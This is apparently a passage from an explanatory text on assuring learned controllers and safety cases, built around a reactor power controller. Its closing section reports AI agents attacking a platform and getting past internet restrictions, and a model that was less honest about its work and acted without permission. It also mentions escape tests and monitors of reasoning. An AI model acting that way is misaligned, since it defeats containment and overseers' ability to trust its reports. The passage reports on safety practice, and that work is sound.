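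Keeping the guard separate from the shutdown system makes it less likely that both fail at once. Suppose the guard fails on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when the reactor needs it, and the shutdown system on 1 in 10,000. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 occasion in 10 million. But if both rely on the same flow meter, and that meter sticks at a high reading on 1 occasion in 1,000, they fail together at least that often. The designers could avoid this shared failure by having the shutdown system measure fuel temperature instead.

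### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

All these guards enforce limits that someone has written down. An *out-of-distribution detector* instead raises an alarm when conditions are unlike those in training, even if no rule covers them.

A simple detector measures the distance from the current readings to the nearest ones in the training log. In this example, 10 points of flow or 20 °C of coolant temperature counts as one unit. The cold start at 48% flow and 280 °C is 1.2 units from the nearest training state, which had 60% flow and the same temperature, so the detector raises an alarm if its threshold is one unit. A detector that checked each reading separately would not raise an alarm, because training included 48% flow and 280 °C, though not together. The distance detector also raises no alarm at 59% flow and 280 °C, which is only 0.1 units from the same training state, although withdrawing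 the rods there breaks the rule.

Another method raises an alarm when the controller has low confidence in its choice of action. This would be misleading for the weighted-sum controller, which holds the rods when its sum is above 1. In a pump trip at 312 °C, the sum is 1.1, so close to the threshold that the detector might raise an alarm even though the controller is right. In the cold start, the controller is wrong, but the detector is less likely to raise an alarm because the sum is −0.5, much further from the threshold.

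False alarms are a further problem. A detector that wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of minutes produces 0.01 × 1,440 = 14.4 false alarms a day, or about 5,300 a year. If a truly unfamiliar condition arises once a year, fewer than 1 alarm in 5,000 is real. Spending ten minutes investigating each alarm would take operators nearly two and a half hours a day. They might well begin to acknowledge alarms without investigating, or ask for the detector to be switched off.

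To cut false alarms to one a month, the designers would need a rate of about 0.002% a minute. They could raise the alarm threshold, but a threshold of 1.3 units would also miss the cold start. They could also group alarms, because neighbouring minutes are alike and 14 alarms may all come from one unusual quarter of an hour.

### Stopping or asking for help

A detector is more useful if the controller acts cautiously when the alarm goes off. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that agents that are uncertain or in unfamiliar conditions should ask a person for help and take a safe fallback action until help arrives. Constant supervision is impractical with many agents, and people may be too slow to check every action. Plaut accepts that even requests for help become unmanageable if each supervisor has too many agents.

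Plaut and his collaborators tried this on CoinRun, the game in which agents run past the coin once it is no longer at the end of the level. When the agent asked for help, a mentor that knew the real goal played the rest of the level. Some established detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Two simple methods did best, though with only moderate success. One asked when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed probability worked because missing the coin did no harm and the agent kept playing until it eventually asked, but in the reactor the rods might already be out by then.

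Plaut also has a theoretical result about an agent that can make irreparable mistakes and cannot start again. Without help, such an agent may face two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and can only find out which is which by trying. Plaut and his collaborators prove that if a mentor can demonstrate the right action, there is an algorithm for which both the average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the rate of requests for help fall towards zero over time. For example, if the total number of requests grew as the square root of the number of days, the agent would have asked 10 times after 100 days and 100 times after 10,000 days.

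The proof assumes that a mentor is available, that the agent can measure exactly how similar two states are, and that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. It also needs standard technical assumptions about the complexity of the learning problem. The assumption about similarity can fail in the reactor, where states at 60% and 59% flow are almost identical but require different actions. A measure of similarity would have to treat the two sides of the 60% line as far apart, and the designers can build that in only if they already know that the line matters.

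In another proof, the agent has no mentor and can only act or abstain. It starts with familiar states and cautiously explores less familiar ones. The proof assumes that each state is independent of the last and that rewards never drop suddenly as conditions become less familiar. A reactor satisfies neither assumption, since its state depends on its state a minute earlier and the penalty begins abruptly at 60% flow. Doing nothing is also not always a safe way to abstain, as the pump trip at full power showed.

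Language models respond to a simple version of this idea. Plaut reports a test of 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers. Precise instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The test didn't show whether a reminder about safety, without the option to quit, would have had the same effect.

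### Controllers that come to rely on the guard

A guard that is active during training can also cause the controller to learn an unwanted rule. Suppose the reactor controller proposes a withdrawal at 50% flow and the guard holds the rods. The plant behaves as if the controller had proposed to hold them, so both proposals earn the same reward and the penalty for withdrawing never applies. The controller may then learn to propose a withdrawal whenever operators want more power, regardless of flow. This is worse than the original learned rule, which held the rods after a pump trip at full power. The new rule does no harm until someone disables the guard for maintenance or the guard's flow meter sticks.

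*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compared Snake players that had trained with and without a shield. The table gives wins in 1,000 games.

| Training | Shield off in the test | Shield on in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 741 | 925 |

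The training method hardly mattered when the shield was on, but players that had trained behind a shield did worse when it was off. Penalties for blocked moves only partly reduced this gap.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and found that some came to depend on the guard while others did not. In a two-dimensional spacecraft-docking task, agents trained with one type of guard succeeded 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off. Adding a penalty whenever the guard intervened changed those rates to 73% and 46%. In the three-dimensional version, agents trained with the penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the guard on and 92% with it off. Even the random seed affected whether an agent became dependent. Agents trained with no guard but with a penalty for breaking the limits were consistently among the best when tested without a guard.

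Training behind a guard can still be better than training without one if the task is hard to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) used six tasks in which agents could observe only part of their surroundings and rarely earned a reward. Agents that never had a shield averaged 1,023 violations after learning. Agents that lost their shield abruptly after 1,000 training episodes averaged 502, and those whose shield was phased out averaged 5. These agents kept learning as the shield disappeared, so they experienced penalties that the Snake players never did. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a humanoid robot was trained with a barrier function as both a filter and part of its reward. It then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs safely without a guard.

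Oh et al. (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that an agent's dependence on its guard need not matter. They prove that an agent trained to the optimum behind a perfect guard, and used with the same guard, performs as well as the best possible safe policy. A perfect guard blocks every action that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, and no other actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls it critical to use the same guard in training and operation, so that the agent learns to avoid triggering unnecessary interventions. Otherwise it may keep proposing actions that the guard overrides.

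Their argument is strong as long as the guard stays on and works, but the reactor's designers have to plan for it failing or being switched off. They can first train the controller without the guard in the simulator, where violations hurt nobody, and penalise every violation. They can then continue training with the guard active in some episodes, and test the controller with and without it.

### Whether a guard replaces verification

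The argument for relying on the guard is that it is far easier to verify than the network. An engineer can check the one-line flow guard by reading it, and its guarantee holds for any controller whose output passes through it, including a newly retrained one. On this view, the designers could leave the network unverified and spend their effort on the guard.

But a guard inherits every gap in the specification. A guard built from the rule that covers only pump trips would allow the cold-start withdrawal. A guard on total flow would miss a blocked coolant channel, and a Simplex switch inherits any error in its model of the plant. If the designers overlooked a condition when they planned the training, it may well be missing from the guard too, because the same people often write both.

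The controller's quality matters even for rules the guard covers. Suppose again that the guard fails 1 in 1,000 times that it is needed. If the controller proposes a forbidden withdrawal once a year, one gets through about every 1,000 years. If it has learned to rely on the guard and proposes one every day, one gets through about every 2.7 years. The designers should therefore log every intervention and investigate it as a fault in the controller, even though the guard prevented harm.

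## Deciding whether to accept the controller

The person who approves the reactor controller has usually not run the tests or written the proof, so they need an *assurance case*, called a *safety case* when it concerns safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

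The *claim* is what the signer has to believe, and the *evidence* is material such as the test record or a proof. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose the designers claim that their original controller obeys the 60% rule and present 30,000 clean sessions. The claim is false even though the evidence is genuine. The mistake is in the unwritten argument that those sessions included every condition that matters.

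### A case for the reactor

Suppose the designers have found the cold-start fault, retrained the controller on varied low-flow episodes and repeated every check on the new version. Their main claim is that this version, with its guard and the separate shutdown system, is safe enough to adjust this reactor's power from cold shutdown to full power, using the current sensors. The table lists the supporting claims, with invented results.

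| Claim | Evidence | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% rule and the fuel-temperature limit cover the ways the controller could damage the fuel | Hazard analysis, reviewed by plant operators | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| Training separated low flow from hot coolant | Counts of every combination, with no unexplained empty cells | Variables missing from the list, badly placed dividing lines |
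| The controller breaks the rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions | 30,000 independent sessions without a violation | Conditions that the test generator never produces |
| A directed search would probably expose a narrow rule | A search that caught 9 of 10 planted faults and found none in the controller | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| The network never chooses "withdraw" at a flow reading below 62% | A proof over the whole specified range | Wrong readings, bugs in the verifier |
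| The controller holds the rods because of low flow, whatever the temperature or alarm | Queries that vary every input, matched by a short decision tree | Combinations that nobody queried |
| The guard blocks every withdrawal at a reading below 62% | Code review, and tests with a dummy controller that always proposes "withdraw" | The guard and the network use the same flow meter |
| The shutdown system protects the fuel if the controller and guard both fail | Tests of the real emergency rods and their own temperature sensors | Overheating far from any sensor |

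The signer should probably read the last column first. Other evidence must cover each weakness, or a named person must accept it. For example, the proof covers readings that the test generator never produced. Neither the proof nor the guard covers a flow meter stuck at 100%, so only the shutdown system covers that fault. Nothing in the table covers a blocked coolant channel far from a temperature sensor. The signer can ask for more sensors, limit the power or accept the risk in writing.

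The 30,000 sessions are still useful alongside the proof, which concerns only one rule about one command. The sessions also show whether the fuel stays cool in the simulator, and they could expose a mistake in the proof's set-up, such as a temperature range that starts at 311 °C.

### When the evidence fails together

Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a serious fault at 20% before any checks, and two checking methods each miss a tenth of such faults. If they miss faults independently, only 1 fault in 100 gets past both, and two clean results lower the chance of a serious fault to about 0.25%.

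If half of each method's misses are faults that appear only in conditions the simulator can't produce, both methods miss those faults every time. Together they then miss about 5.3% of faults, and two clean results lower the chance of a fault only to 1.3%. A third method of the same quality, run on the same simulator, would lower it to 1.2%.

The signer should therefore ask which single mistake would undermine several claims at once. For the reactor, a wrong pump model in the simulator would affect the training, the test sessions and the search. If the specification left out a hazard, the proof and the guard would not cover it either.

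Evidence from a different source helps more than another simulated test. The designers could connect the learned controller to the real plant's sensors and log its outputs while a conventional controller moves the rods. This would expose differences between real and simulated readings. It wouldn't show what happens after the learned controller makes a mistake, because its outputs never reach the rods.

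### What reopens the decision

Acceptance applies to one version of the controller, with particular sensors, in a stated range of conditions. Retraining changes the weights, so the designers have to repeat the proof, the queries and the search, and normally restart the count of clean sessions. They can keep the hazard analysis and the guard's code review if the task and the plant are the same.

**New sensors** can undermine the case for accepting the controller even if the network stays the same. Suppose the old flow meter could read at most 2 points too high, but its replacement can read 4 points too high. A reading of 63% could then mean a flow of 59%, but the proof and the guard both allow withdrawal at that reading.

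A **new operating range** is also a reason to reconsider whether to accept the controller. For example, new fuel might let the coolant run at 340 °C, when the specification only covers temperatures up to 330 °C. More frequent cold starts are another reason to reconsider.

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) recommend considering automatic monitoring for *data drift*, in which the original data no longer represents what the system encounters in use. They also warn that retraining can introduce new biases, and that a model may do worse in a new setting, for example when a fire-detection model is moved from an auxiliary building to a room with safety equipment.

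Every update to a controller that keeps learning in service would reopen the decision whether to accept it. The regulators note that evidence of such a system's past performance can quickly become obsolete. The reactor's designers can avoid this by freezing the weights in the plant, retraining a copy elsewhere and submitting it as a new version. They should also reopen the case whenever the guard blocks an attempted withdrawal below 62%, because the proof ruled out such attempts.

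### What nuclear regulators ask for

The three regulators' joint paper, which they say is neither a requirement nor guidance, classifies uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. The reactor controller belongs in the most demanding group, where a failure could significantly affect safety and people may not have time to check each action. A system in this group has to work properly, or more robust equipment has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

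According to the three regulators, no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. This is consistent with the rule of three, because that rule covers only the mix of conditions in the test, and the regulators are concerned with how the component performs in a plant. They also think testing alone cannot give significant assurance about most AI systems. They mainly suggest getting reliability from the surrounding design, by using the simplest suitable technology and having conventional systems limit the AI's outputs.

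*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) explains that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. Because AI runs on digital equipment, it must still meet the existing requirements for instrumentation and control systems, which depend on how important the function is to safety. At the time of the report, nuclear plants were using AI only for work unrelated to safety.

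The NRC then had more than 500 of its regulatory guides checked for gaps. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports possible gaps in 71 of them. The recommendations included new guidance on testing for rare events and on fail-safe design, both directly relevant to the cold start. The working group preferred guidance and ranked new regulations among its least favoured options. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

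In November 2026 the NRC still described its framework as generally sufficient, with some areas that may need clarification. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a March 2026 review of a draft report on a trial safety evaluation of machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment. This is a much easier case than a controller that moves rods.

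The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has also published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a technical report in a series that presents good practices and practical experience.

### Standards for industry and aviation

The general safety standard IEC 61508 predates most machine learning. To address this gap, ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that relates AI development to the usual safety process and discusses how IEC 61508 applies. Its analysis of what can go wrong in training concerns *offline* training, which ends before the system enters service.

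A follow-up, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, such as the reactor's guard. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

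In aviation, *learning assurance* means planned steps that give confidence in a learned component, including how it generalises beyond its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning set out such steps for systems that learn from fixed datasets. It left reinforcement learning for later and did not cover systems that keep learning in service.

The University of York's AMLAS assurance method builds a safety argument alongside each stage of developing a machine-learning component. York's AMLAS-RL (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. These methods set out which claims designers need to support and when, but designers still have to supply the evidence.

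### Learned controllers in safety functions

A *safety function* is one the plant relies on to prevent harm, such as shutting down the reactor when the fuel gets too hot. Adjusting power for the grid is an ordinary control task, although a mistake there can make a shutdown necessary.

The case for keeping learned controllers out of safety functions is strongest when a simple device can do the job. A circuit that drops the emergency rods above a set temperature needs no training, and engineers can list the ways it fails. Replacing it with a network would add uncertainty for little benefit. The three regulators write that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify. They also warn that the same AI system could fail in the same way at several plants.

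Supporters of limited use can answer that a small network with a proof that covers every input has stronger evidence behind it than much conventional software. The regulators do not rule this out, since they expect that better verification methods may eventually justify relying on AI where failure is serious. Some safety tasks may also be too complex for a simple threshold. For example, a network might recognise a blocked channel from the pattern of many temperature readings.

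One compromise is to let such a network trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. If it misses a blocked channel, the conventional system still works as before. False alarms would be a problem, though, because every unnecessary shutdown puts demands on the protection equipment, and regulators want to keep those demands low.

For the example reactor, the signer can reasonably reject a learned shutdown system and accept the learned power controller behind its guard. The decision on the blocked-channel detector is less clear-cut. A proof about its readings would not show that it recognises real blockages, and few plants could supply enough real blockages to test it.

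### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI companies have started to adopt safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do so.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its frontier models. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research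 to internal use, and again before external release.

OpenAI's stated reason is that its ability to understand, align and secure models must stay ahead of their rapidly growing capabilities. It had also strengthened its requirements after July 2026, when agents it was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded from the attack that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

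The timing differs from the reactor's case because a reactor controller in training can damage only simulated fuel, so its designers can wait until they want to connect it to a plant. But a frontier model can affect the outside world during training if its isolation fails. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

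Some of the proposed evidence resembles the evidence for the reactor. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from its test environments. This is a directed search, and its results depend on how capable the attackers are. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the programs that score it in training, so that the model does not learn to conceal bad intentions from monitors that read that reasoning. But a general-purpose model has no rule for acceptable behaviour as short as the 60% limit on flow that the reactor's designers can check.

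In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice. He also praises the company for cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.
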